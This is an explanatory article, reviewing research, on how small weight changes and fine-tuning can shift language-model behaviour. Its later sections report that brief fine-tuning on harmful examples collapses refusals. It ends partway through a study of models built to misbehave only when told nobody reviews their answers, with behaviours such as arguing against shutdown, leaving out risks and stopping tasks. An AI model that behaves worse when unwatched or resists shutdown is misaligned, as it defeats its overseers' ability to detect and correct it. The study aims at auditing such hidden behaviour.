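# Why small weight changes can shift a neural network's dispositions, and whether successor models will share the property

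## What changes when a model is fine-tuned, and what makes a change small?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. A training procedure, not the developer, sets these numbers. A language model is a neural network that continues text. Anyone who has a trained model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples or rewards. Fine-tuning turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, and it can also change the assistant's manner, honesty or readiness to help with harmful requests.

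Most disturbances of a language model's weights make little difference to what it writes, yet some small changes alter its behaviour across many unrelated situations. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. The leading models have more than a trillion parameters, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a fine-tuning study by the AI company Thinking Machines. Conclusions about them therefore usually involve some extrapolation.

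### Weights, layers and training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a network as layers of simple processing units, with a weight for the strength of each connection between units. The weights of a layer form one or more matrices. The layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector, *x*), multiplies it by a matrix *W*, and usually applies a simple function to the result. In an image network, early layers may respond to edges, and deeper layers may combine those responses to detect faces. The network learns these intermediate steps during training, without anyone programming them.

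Most current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to let the computation at one word draw on other words in the text. For each token (a word or word fragment), the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. An edit to a single weight matrix in an early layer can therefore affect every layer after it.

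Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from what the developer wants. Gradient descent computes, for each weight, how the loss would respond to a slight increase in that weight, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) likens each weight to a knob. An engineer chooses the network's design, the data or reward, and the loss, and the optimiser then turns all the knobs. The same article describes an edit made without an optimiser, in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, repaired a failing control network for a simulated car in one reply by writing new values for 3.5% of the network's weights. But almost all the edits researchers have studied come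 from gradient descent.

Fine-tuning takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts and desired responses, and the loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to each token of those responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers to a prompt and a grader scores them, so the developer doesn't need to supply a desired response. The update then makes the higher-scoring answers more probable and the others less probable. The grader can be as simple as a program that checks the final number in an answer to a maths problem.

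Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) supply very different amounts of information. Thinking Machines reasons that a supervised example can teach something at every token, whereas an RL answer marked right or wrong provides about one bit, however long it is. On that assumption, its RL runs on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, provided only about 320,000 bits. This estimate concerns how much information the model needs capacity to store, and doesn't establish how broadly that information will affect its behaviour.

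### A disposition is a rate

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, measured as the share of responses that show the behaviour over a range of prompts. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about cooking, money, history and family, and 20 of its answers recommend something dangerous. The rate is 2%. If fine-tuning raises it to 20%, the disposition has changed a great deal, even though 800 of the answers still contain no dangerous advice.

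A single striking answer is weak evidence of a disposition, because language models normally choose each token partly at random. The same prompt can produce a harmless reply on one run and a harmful one on the next, so researchers must sample repeatedly to tell whether a behavior is rare or habitual.

A stored fact is different again. That Canberra is the capital of Australia bears on a limited set of questions, and an edit that replaced Canberra with Sydney could succeed completely while leaving the model's advice on medicine or money as it was. Dangerous advice has no such subject matter, since it can turn up wherever someone asks for advice. (The line is not perfectly sharp: a model that takes the current year to be 2019 will give odd answers on many topics.)

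The measured rate also depends on the prompts. If a model was trained on examples of bad medical advice, its rate may be far higher on medical questions (in-domain prompts) than on other questions (out-of-domain prompts), and a single average would hide the difference. The out-of-domain rate is needed to show that a disposition has spread beyond the subject of the training examples.

*On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) points out that standard fine-tuning works on one set of parameters that all of a model's objectives share. It sets no weights aside for medical questions, so there is reason to expect that training on them will have some effects elsewhere, but we can't tell from this alone how large those effects will be.

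### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move, which is expensive for a large model. The usual economy is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes the original matrix *W* and trains only a correction to it:

*W′* = *W* + *AB*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *A* has *d* rows and only *r* columns, and *B* has *r* rows and *k* columns. (The original paper writes the product as *BA*, with the letters swapped, and multiplies it by a constant.) One factor starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. The correction *AB* is the weight difference, meaning the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before. After training, the developer can add *AB* to *W*, and can later subtract it to recover the old weights.

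The number *r* caps the correction's rank, the number of independent directions its outputs can span. A rank-1 matrix turns every input into a multiple of one fixed vector, which is why researchers often describe a rank-1 edit as writing a direction into the residual stream.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in mid-sized models, holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 1, *A* is a single column of 4,096 numbers and *B* is a single row of 4,096, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers, or about 0.05% as many. In general, the count is *r*(*d* + *k*). At rank 8, which *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses as its example, training adjusts 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as the full matrix holds.

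Hu, Shen and colleagues guessed that the change a model needs for a new task has low rank, even though its weight matrices do not. Their results with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, supported this. A rank of one or two was enough on their tasks, while full rank would have been 12,288. Using rank 4 on only two kinds of attention matrix shrank the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

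### Measures of size, and how they disagree

A change can be small in the number of parameters it alters, its rank, its length relative to the original weights, or the bytes needed to store it. It can be tiny by one of these measures and as large as possible by another. The table shows three ways to alter the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, at two bytes per stored number.

| Change | Numbers stored | Entries changed | Rank | Storage |
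|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 update | 8,192 | up to 16.8 million | 1 | 16 kB |
| New values on the diagonal only | 4,096 | 4,096 | up to 4,096 | 8 kB |
| Full fine-tuning | 16.8 million | up to 16.8 million | up to 4,096 | 34 MB |

The rank-1 update has few free numbers, but it changes the entry in row *i* and column *j* by *A*ᵢ × *B*ⱼ, so every entry of the matrix changes unless some of those numbers are zero. The diagonal edit changes only one entry in 4,096 and can still have full rank.

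Real fine-tuning can resemble the diagonal case. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after RL and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged. Yet in the four models for which they list ranks, the updates had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. By contrast, *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of the parameters changed in every fine-tuned variant of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, including the one trained with RL.

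Number formats probably explain a good part of this conflict. Models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight is lost to rounding, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *SparseRL-Sync*, using a 30-billion-parameter model during RL. At each step, more than 99% of the weights changed in the optimiser's high-precision copy, but only about 0.6% changed in the BF16 copy that generates the text, and fewer than 0.1% changed in an 8-bit format.

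Rounding may be only part of the explanation. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that RL already tends to avoid changing the weights that carry a matrix's main structure, and that low precision amplifies this pattern.

The share of parameters counted as changed depends as much on the threshold as on the number format. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counted a weight as changed only if it had moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. By that rule, RL changed no weights, with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. Because the share can range from zero to nearly all, a figure reported without its number format and threshold means little.

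Relative length is a steadier measure because it does not depend on a cut-off. It is the length of the weight difference divided by the length of the original weights, ‖*W′* − *W*‖ / ‖*W*‖, where the length of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *What Broke & Why* reports a relative change in the feed-forward layers (those between the attention layers) of about 0.015% for a LoRA run and 0.11% for a full fine-tune. The two runs used models of different sizes, 32 and 14 billion parameters, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

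RL does not always change the weights less than SFT does. *GRRR* (2026) found that in pipelines that apply SFT and then RL, SFT always accounted for most of the total length of the weight change. In the Qwen3-14B variants, however, RL moved the weights about as far as SFT did.

The length of a change doesn't show whether it is concentrated in a few weights or spread across many. If the weights in the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix are all about 0.02 in size, moving every one of them by a thousandth of its value gives a change of length 0.08. Moving a single weight by 0.08, four times its original size, gives the same length.

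Bytes measure how much information an edit contains. In the most extreme case so far, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used RL to bring an 8-billion-parameter model to 91% on a set of school maths problems by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. The 26 bytes do not include the fixed recipe that turns the 13 numbers into changes to the model's matrices, and they don't measure how many weights changed or by how much. The test also measured mathematical skill, which is not a disposition in the sense used here.

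### The puzzle, and three kinds of successor

A network with billions of weights can change in billions of independent directions. Fine-tuning often changes only the behaviour shown in its examples, as one might expect if most weight changes of a given length do almost nothing. But training on a narrow set of harmful examples sometimes produces broadly harmful behaviour, an effect known as emergent misalignment, and the weight difference behind it can be small by several of the measures above. Size alone cannot explain this, since a harmless change may be just as small. The effect depends on the direction of the change and on how the rest of the network processes it.

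Text generation can amplify a small change in a model. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, a few different choices can redirect a whole answer. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after RL on maths problems. The two versions gave nearly the same probabilities at more than 83% of token positions, and at more than 98% under a more cautious training method. Yet when the researchers replaced a small fraction of the original model's tokens with the trained model's choices as it wrote, the original model recovered the gains in accuracy.

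Whether later models will share the property depends on what replaces current models. The most familiar successor is a new version in the same family, often larger and still a transformer. Its developer may continue from the old weights or train new ones from scratch. A stored update *AB* fits only matrices of the same shape, so if the new version is wider, the developer cannot simply add the old update and has to repeat the fine-tuning.

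A successor might instead use an existing architecture other than the transformer. The main examples are state-space models such as Mamba, which carry information forward in a state that they update token by token, whereas a transformer uses attention. Gradient descent sets the weights of these models too, and researchers can fine-tune them and measure the results.

The remaining possibility is that successor models will use an architecture nobody has built yet. Since it can't be tested, the only option is to work out which features of current networks produce the property and ask whether a new design would keep them.

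For all of these successors, whether a disposition passes from the old model to the new is a separate question from whether the new model is equally easy to shift. A model trained from scratch on clean data might inherit none of its predecessor's bad habits and still pick them up from the same small edit.

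## Why do random weight changes mostly leave behaviour intact?

In a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. Almost all of a random weight change therefore has little effect on a given behaviour. This geometry explains much, but not all, of the robustness of current models, which are far less robust to changes in a few individual weights.

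### Random and aimed changes of the same length

Take any number that depends on a model's output, such as the probability that it refuses a certain request, and call it *f*. Its gradient *g* lists the slope of *f* with respect to every weight. If δ is a small enough change to the weights, then

*f*(*w* + δ) − *f*(*w*) ≈ *g* · δ = ‖*g*‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change and the gradient. An aimed change of length *e* points straight along *g*, so cos θ is 1 and *f* shifts by *e*‖*g*‖.

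To find the effect of a random change, we can rotate the axes so that the first one lies along *g*. A unit vector in *n* dimensions has *n* coordinates whose squares add up to 1. A random direction is equally likely to point along any axis, so each square averages 1/*n*. The first coordinate is cos θ, so its typical size is 1/√*n*. A random change of length *e* therefore typically shifts *f* by only *e*‖*g*‖/√*n*.

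For a model with 7 billion weights, √*n* is about 84,000. A random change would have to be about 84,000 times as long as the aimed one to have the same effect, but the slope would stop predicting the effect reliably long before the change reached that length.

Researchers usually describe random noise by σ, the typical amount added to each weight, rather than by its total length, which is about σ√*n*. The √*n* therefore cancels, and *f* shifts by about σ‖*g*‖. With σ = 0.005 and 7 billion weights, the noise has a length of about 420, but an aimed change of length 0.005 would shift *f* as much. If a typical weight is about 0.02 in size, this noise is a quarter as long as the original weights. The fine-tuning runs with known relative lengths moved the weights by about 0.1% of their original length or less.

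The calculation covers one output at a time, but a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Random noise in the weights changes all these scores slightly. If the model always picks the token with the highest score, changes too small to close the gap between the top two have no visible effect.

### Flat and steep directions

The loss needs a separate treatment, because training has already driven its slope close to zero. What remains is the curvature:

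*L*(*w* + δ) − *L*(*w*) ≈ *g* · δ + ½ δᵀ*H*δ

*g* is now the gradient of the loss, and *H* is the matrix of its second derivatives. In a direction with curvature λ, a step of length *e* raises the loss by ½λ*e*². A direction is flat if λ is near zero and steep if λ is large. A random step mixes all directions, so on average it raises the loss by ½*e*² times the average curvature.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 7 billion directions have a curvature of 1 and all the others are perfectly flat. A step along a steep direction then raises the loss 7 million times as much, on average, as a random step of the same length. Real networks don't divide this cleanly, but some evidence suggests that a few directions matter far more than the rest. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites work by Liang and colleagues in which a small number of directions accounted for most of the improvement from fine-tuning.

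Individual behaviours can change even where the training loss is flat. The loss is an average over many kinds of text, and their slopes can cancel in that average. Gan and Isola point out that a model can be at a flat minimum of its overall loss while small weight changes still raise or lower its accuracy on a single task. The same should hold for dispositions. A weight change could make a model much less likely to refuse a harmful request and barely alter how well it predicts ordinary text.

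### Noise, rounding and missing weights

Peng and colleagues (2024) added random changes to the weights of a model trained to refuse harmful requests. The model kept refusing until the changes exceeded a certain size, and then its safety collapsed. They called the range in which it stayed safe a "safety basin". In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added increasing amounts of noise to three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and scored them on general knowledge, school maths, coding and refusal of harmful requests. Each score stayed almost constant inside a basin and fell rapidly outside it. In the Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower than the one for general knowledge, while in the Llama and Qwen models the two were about equally wide.

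A few random directions might be unrepresentative, so Chen and colleagues ran a statistical test on Qwen2.5-7B. They concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave the model's safety score exactly unchanged at σ = 0.01. They then searched for the worst direction of the same length. Every ability they measured had collapsed by the smallest step they plotted along that direction, so the experiment confirms that aimed changes do more damage than random ones but doesn't show exactly how much more.

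The floor of the basin is flat partly because each answer is scored as right or wrong, so a small loss of confidence doesn't change the score. When Chen and colleagues used measures based on probabilities, the curves were smooth. They argue that scoring doesn't fully explain the flatness, because inside the basin a model often constructed its answer differently and still reached the right result.

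They also found that basins become wider and clearer as models grow. The √*n* calculation can't explain this, because the √*n* cancels for a given σ. Larger models must either be less sensitive to each unit of noise or have larger gaps between their top answer and the alternatives.

Weight changes from fine-tuning fall between random noise and the worst case. Chen and colleagues took the weight differences from three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and scaled each to the same length as the random noise. The difference from Alibaba's own later version of the model behaved much like random noise, and the difference from training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, gave a narrower basin. Ten training steps on harmful examples produced a direction along which refusals collapsed quickly, while maths, coding and general knowledge stayed intact. This last result matters most here because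 the change targeted one disposition and was nearly random with respect to the model's abilities.

Quantisation, which stores weights in fewer bits, is similar to making small random changes. If a group of weights lies between −0.06 and 0.06, four bits allow 16 evenly spaced values, about 0.008 apart, and rounding to the nearest one moves a weight by roughly 0.002 on average. Nearly every weight changes, but the errors are mostly unrelated to any particular behaviour, and performance usually drops only slightly. Pruning, which sets weights to zero or removes whole layers, also often does limited damage. It is weaker evidence about random changes, though, because pruning methods usually remove the parts that seem to matter least.

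Yu and colleagues reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) that deleting one particular weight from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model destroyed its ability to write coherent text and reduced its accuracy on standard tests to the level of guessing. This is compatible with the basin, because noise with σ = 0.005 moves that weight, like any other, by about 0.005, whereas deleting it moves it by its whole value. Changing one chosen weight is also targeted, not random, even if the person making the change doesn't know what the weight does.

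Outliers also make rounding less accurate. If the group above contained one weight of 0.6, the sixteen evenly spaced values would have to cover a range ten times as wide, and most of the other weights would round to zero. Quantisation methods therefore often treat outliers separately.

### Fine-tuning updates survive heavy editing

The geometry also applies to the difference between a model's original and fine-tuned weights. In *On the Editability of Delta Parameters in Post-Trained Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) altered this difference in several fine-tuned models, added it back to the original weights and tested the results. In one family of edits, they multiplied a randomly chosen share *p* of the entries by a number *k*, and the rest by (1 − *kp*)/(1 − *p*) to compensate. Setting *k* = 0 removes the chosen entries, while *k* = −1 flips their signs, so that each of those weights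 moves in the opposite direction from fine-tuning.

The compensation keeps the average multiplier at exactly 1, so the edited update is the original update plus a random error that averages zero. Tang and colleagues derive a formula for the size of this error, which gives a length of about |1 − *k*|√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) times that of the original update.

| Edit | Factor on remaining entries | Length of error relative to update | Result |
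|---|---|---|---|
| Drop 90% of entries | 10 | 3 | Performance largely kept, in earlier work on a method called DARE |
| Flip 60% of signs | 4 | 2.4 | Llama-3-8B still did reasonably well on school maths |
| Flip 90% of signs | 19 | 6 | Almost no loss for an image model on several tasks |

In the last two rows, most entries point the wrong way, and the error is several times longer than the update. The model still works because the error is random, while the update has a direction that matters. On school maths, Llama-3-8B lost almost no accuracy until the error was about 1.4 times as long as the update, but its accuracy declined steadily after that.

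The individual values in a weight update matter little as long as its overall direction survives. When Tang and colleagues raised the size of every entry to the power 0.5 or 1.5 and then restored the average size, accuracy on school maths went from 75.5% to 74.7% and 75.4% respectively. A method called BitDelta keeps each entry's sign but gives all entries the same size, which reduces performance only modestly. If the original entries follow a bell curve, this version has a cosine of about 0.8 with the original, so it points mostly the same way. Under the same assumption, shuffling all the sizes among the entries while keeping the signs lowers the cosine to about 0.64. In the experiments, this noticeably reduced accuracy in maths but hardly affected a test of science questions. Changing the average size did more harm than any of these edits, as one would expect, since it shortens or lengthens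 the aimed part of the update.

Tang and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Nearly all their tests measured ability. The test that came closest to measuring a disposition was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and there too the power edits moved the score by less than one point. If harmful dispositions behave the same way, randomly damaging an update would be a poor way to erase one, but they did not test this.

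### Neural Thickets

Robustness to noise usually means that noise doesn't make a model worse. In March 2026, Gan and Isola reported that in large models it often makes the model better at a given task. They worked with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and added independent bell-curve noise to every weight. To measure how common improvements were, they defined the solution density:

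δ(*m*) = P[*s*(*w* + ε) ≥ *s*(*w*) + *m*], with ε drawn from *N*(0, σ²*I*)

δ(*m*) is the probability that a noisy copy of the model scores at least *m* points higher than the original on a task. Here, σ is 0.005.

The density rose with model size. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share of noisy copies that matched or beat the original grew from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, it grew from 8% to 60%. These figures include copies in which the noise made no difference, but the density also rose with size when Gan and Isola required a gain of 5 points.

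They describe small models as haystacks, with few experts nearby, and large ones as thickets, with many. The experts seemed to be specialists. Among 500 noisy copies tested on seven tasks in maths, coding, writing and chemistry, those that ranked high on one task often ranked low on another. Rankings on different tasks became less correlated as models grew.

Gan and Isola built a method called RandOpt to exploit this. It makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, scores each on 200 practice problems, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers to each new question by vote. With the same training computation, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6% without any gradient steps.

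Choosing the best of many random weight changes is a weak way of aiming for a higher score. If the shift in a score followed the first-order calculation, the best of 5,000 random changes would shift it by about 3.7 times the typical amount, while a gradient-aimed change of the same length in a 7-billion-parameter model would shift it by 84,000 times the typical amount. RandOpt's successes therefore suggest that a change needs very little aim to produce a large gain on these tasks, not that random search is comparable to gradient descent at finding the best direction.

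Part of the gain also had little to do with reasoning. In one test of a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of the final accuracy came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

Gan and Isola looked for the cause in a much smaller network that predicts the next point on a curve. A thicket appeared when they trained it on several kinds of curve. Random changes to the untrained network produced nothing useful, and a network trained only on straight lines already predicted them so well that random changes could not improve it. Variety in the training data seems to matter, though Gan and Isola leave open whether this explains the effect in language models.

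### A frozen model gains almost as much

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, October 2026) reproduced the gains and then obtained most of them without changing the weights. Dufour and colleagues drew one random number for each token in the vocabulary and added these numbers to the logits at every step of every answer. Each set of numbers gives the model a slight, fixed preference for some tokens over others. The researchers made many sets, kept the 50 that did best on practice problems and took a vote on the answers, as RandOpt does.

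The results below are for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Every method except the first uses a vote of 50.

| Method | Candidates tried | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | none | 63.3% |
| Noise on all weights | 1,000 | 74.7% |
| Noise on all weights | 5,000 | 80.7% |
| Random logit bias, frozen weights | 1,000 | 81.3% |
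| Ordinary random sampling, no selection | none | 77.7% |

The gap between 81.3% and 74.7% overstates the advantage of the logit method, because noise on the weights does nearly as well when it gets more candidates. Under Gan and Isola's original test conditions, with 5,000 candidates each, the logit method scored 72.7% and weight noise scored 70.0%. Across 28 combinations of model and task, Dufour and colleagues could not distinguish the methods in 22. The logit bias was clearly better in three and clearly worse in three. The methods therefore perform about equally well, which is enough to show that such gains don't require experts hidden in the weights.

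The last row of the table suggests that much of the gain comes from taking the most common of many answers. The original model's answers vary across 50 samples, and the most common one is right more often than any single attempt. Weaker models also needed selection, because too many of their unfiltered answers were wrong.

Other tests also counted against the idea of nearby experts. The 50 best noise directions for Countdown were no more alike than random pairs. The best single copy beat the original by 11 points on the practice problems but by only 2.4 on new ones, which suggests that much of its apparent skill was luck. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in preliminary experiments on smaller Qwen2.5 models. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best of 1,000 noisy copies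 raised accuracy on GSM8K from 61.5% to 66.1% but scored slightly below the original on MATH-500.

A guided search in a 3-billion-parameter model found one exception, a copy that scored 34.5% on Countdown, against 15.5% for the original. Later searches failed to find that region of weight space again, so strong single experts may exist near the original weights but be much rarer than the word "thicket" implies.

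Dufour and colleagues also tested how well a simple shift in the logits describes the effect of weight noise. The first-order approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred next token at σ = 0.001, 47.2% at σ = 0.004 and 25.3% at σ = 0.006. RandOpt uses noise between 0.001 and 0.003, so the approximation covers a good part of its range. But Gan and Isola measured solution density at 0.005, where the approximation mostly fails. Their language experiments also used models with up to 32 billion parameters, while those in the reply stopped at 7 billion.

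The measured rise in solution density with model size therefore still stands, as do the gains from RandOpt. But the claim that these gains reveal a dense population of task experts in the weights has lost most of its support, at least up to 7 billion parameters. So has the claim that voting over ordinary samples is a much weaker method, since it did about as well on strong models. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) suggests instead that thickets arise because the noise sometimes pushes a model into a state where it uses an ability it already has. That would fit both sets of results, because it doesn't require the noise to create any expertise.

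Neither side measured dispositions such as honesty or willingness to help with harmful requests. Gan and Isola mention "thickets of personalities" as a possibility but did not test for them. The closest example in their data is a habit of writing answers in the wrong format, which the selected copies largely corrected. This correction shows that some habits are easy to shift, but they had selected those copies for their scores on practice problems, where a wrongly formatted answer counted as an error.

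## How few parameters can shift a disposition?

A targeted weight change can be small in the number of parameters it adjusts as well as in length. Training 13 parameters has raised a language model's maths score, and deleting 20 neurons has changed how a small model reacts when a user contradicts it. Edits this small seem to work mainly when the model can already produce the behaviour. However, there is less evidence for dispositions than for skills, and much of it comes from edits to far more than 13 parameters.

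### Training in a random subspace

Researchers were counting how many numbers it takes to specify a change to a network before large language models existed. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced the idea with a toy problem that has 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100. The first group must add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave 990 independent directions in which one can move from any solution without breaking any of them. Subtracting 990 from 1,000 gives the problem's intrinsic dimension, 10.

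Nobody can work this number out directly for a real network, so Li and colleagues estimated it by training inside a small random slice of weight space:

*w* = *w*₀ + *Pz*

Here *w*₀ stands for the starting weights, and *z* is a list of *d* trainable numbers that all start at zero. *P* is a fixed random matrix that turns those *d* numbers into a change to every weight. Li and colleagues raised *d* until the network reached 90% of its normal accuracy. A network with 199,210 weights that recognises handwritten digits needed about 750 trainable numbers.

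*P* is random, but the resulting change is not, because gradient descent optimizes *z* to find a good combination of the *d* random directions. This can work with a small *d* because the set of solutions has so many dimensions. In the toy problem, ten random directions are enough to reach the 990-dimensional set of solutions.

The drawback of training very few numbers is that the weights have to move further. A random *d*-dimensional subspace of an *n*-dimensional space captures only about √(*d*/*n*) of the gradient's length. With 200 trainable numbers in a model of 355 million weights, that is 0.075%. The weights would have to move about 1,300 times as far as they would along the full gradient to get the same first-order effect.

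*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to pretrained language models, which had already learned from a large body of text. One task was to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. On this task, RoBERTa-Large (about 355 million parameters) needed only 207 trainable numbers to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. The smaller RoBERTa-Base needed 896.

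Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured at intervals how many parameters each of six tasks required. The number kept falling as pretraining went on, even though the pretraining text did not include the tasks. They interpret this as compression, in which the more a model has learned about language, the less information is needed to specify a new task.

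These counts depend heavily on the 90% threshold. When Li and colleagues required 100% of normal performance, the number of parameters needed varied widely and sometimes came close to the total number of weights. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) adds that the estimate depends on the optimiser as well as the tolerance. In its small test networks, pruning weights and then fine-tuning the remaining ones often reached a low loss with fewer parameters than random-subspace training. A figure such as 207 is therefore the number that one procedure needed, and a better one might need fewer.

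### TinyLoRA

An ordinary LoRA adapter (the set of trained corrections) can't shrink to a few hundred parameters. Even at rank 1, an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million, because every matrix needs its own column and row. Morris and colleagues designed TinyLoRA, the method behind their 13-parameter result, to remove this limit.

TinyLoRA starts by splitting each weight matrix into rank-1 pieces, ordered by strength. This is a standard operation called singular value decomposition. The method keeps only the strongest *r* pieces, which was two in the main experiments, and builds the correction by mixing them:

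*W′* = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ

*U* and *V* contain the directions of the chosen pieces, and Σ contains their strengths. The matrices *P*₁ to *P*ᵤ are random and have only *r* rows and *r* columns. All of these stay fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers *v*₁ to *v*ᵤ.

The last step is to share these numbers between matrices. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 80 layers with seven matrices to adapt in each, so even one number per matrix would take 560 numbers. If all the matrices share the same *v*, the total can fall to one. The correction to each matrix has a rank of at most two, but changing one shared number alters matrices throughout the model.

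Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the GSM8K maths problems. When they trained only 13 parameters, reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised training raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%. Training a single parameter with reinforcement learning added about four percentage points.

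The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain because the reported starting score varies. In one set of results, the gain is 15 points. In a second set, for training on harder maths problems, the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raises its score to only 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points. Morris and colleagues took the 88.2% baseline from another group's paper, so the two groups may have prompted or graded the model differently.

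The second set of results also covers five other maths tests, most of them much harder, where the model had more room to improve.

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | Average of all six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% |

On average, 13 numbers delivered about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and 196 delivered 87% of it.

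Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs fewer parameters than supervised training because its signal is cleaner. Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce everything in a worked solution, including its wording and layout as well as its method. A reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so over many attempts the effects of features that help produce right answers add up, while the effects of other features cancel out.

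They also suggest that so few numbers could be enough because the model may already have the knowledge it needs, so training only has to change its style, for example by making its answers longer. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems during pretraining. None of this shows that 13 numbers could change a disposition such as honesty.

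### Bringing out behaviour that is already there

Researchers distinguish elicitation, which brings out something a model can already do, from teaching it something new. If TinyLoRA mostly elicits, its edits can be tiny because they only have to make the model use a skill it already has.

Other work on skills supports this account. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and colleagues found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits of information, often from a single example, can unlock much of its best performance.

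Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, extended the idea from skills to dispositions. They wanted to detect behaviour that a model shows only in situations an auditor might not think to test. Their method trains the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but updates only a random share *p* of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up from a smaller share than a model that doesn't. To measure this, they calculate

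*R* = (behaviour score with share *p* trained) / (behaviour score with all of them trained)

If *R* is close to 1, the limited edit worked about as well as the full one.

Kane and colleagues first tested the method on five pairs of models built from Qwen3-8B. In each pair, one model misbehaved only when its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) stated that nobody would review its answers. The other model always behaved well. The hidden behaviours were:

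- endorsing faulty reasoning
- leaving out obvious risks
- stopping partway through a task
- arguing against being shut down
- recommending quick fixes that cause trouble later

The researchers could not tell the models in a pair apart using ten kinds of prompt designed to expose the hidden behaviour. They then trained 5% of the parameters on 450 examples that did not mention review. After this training, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its partner did in all five pairs.

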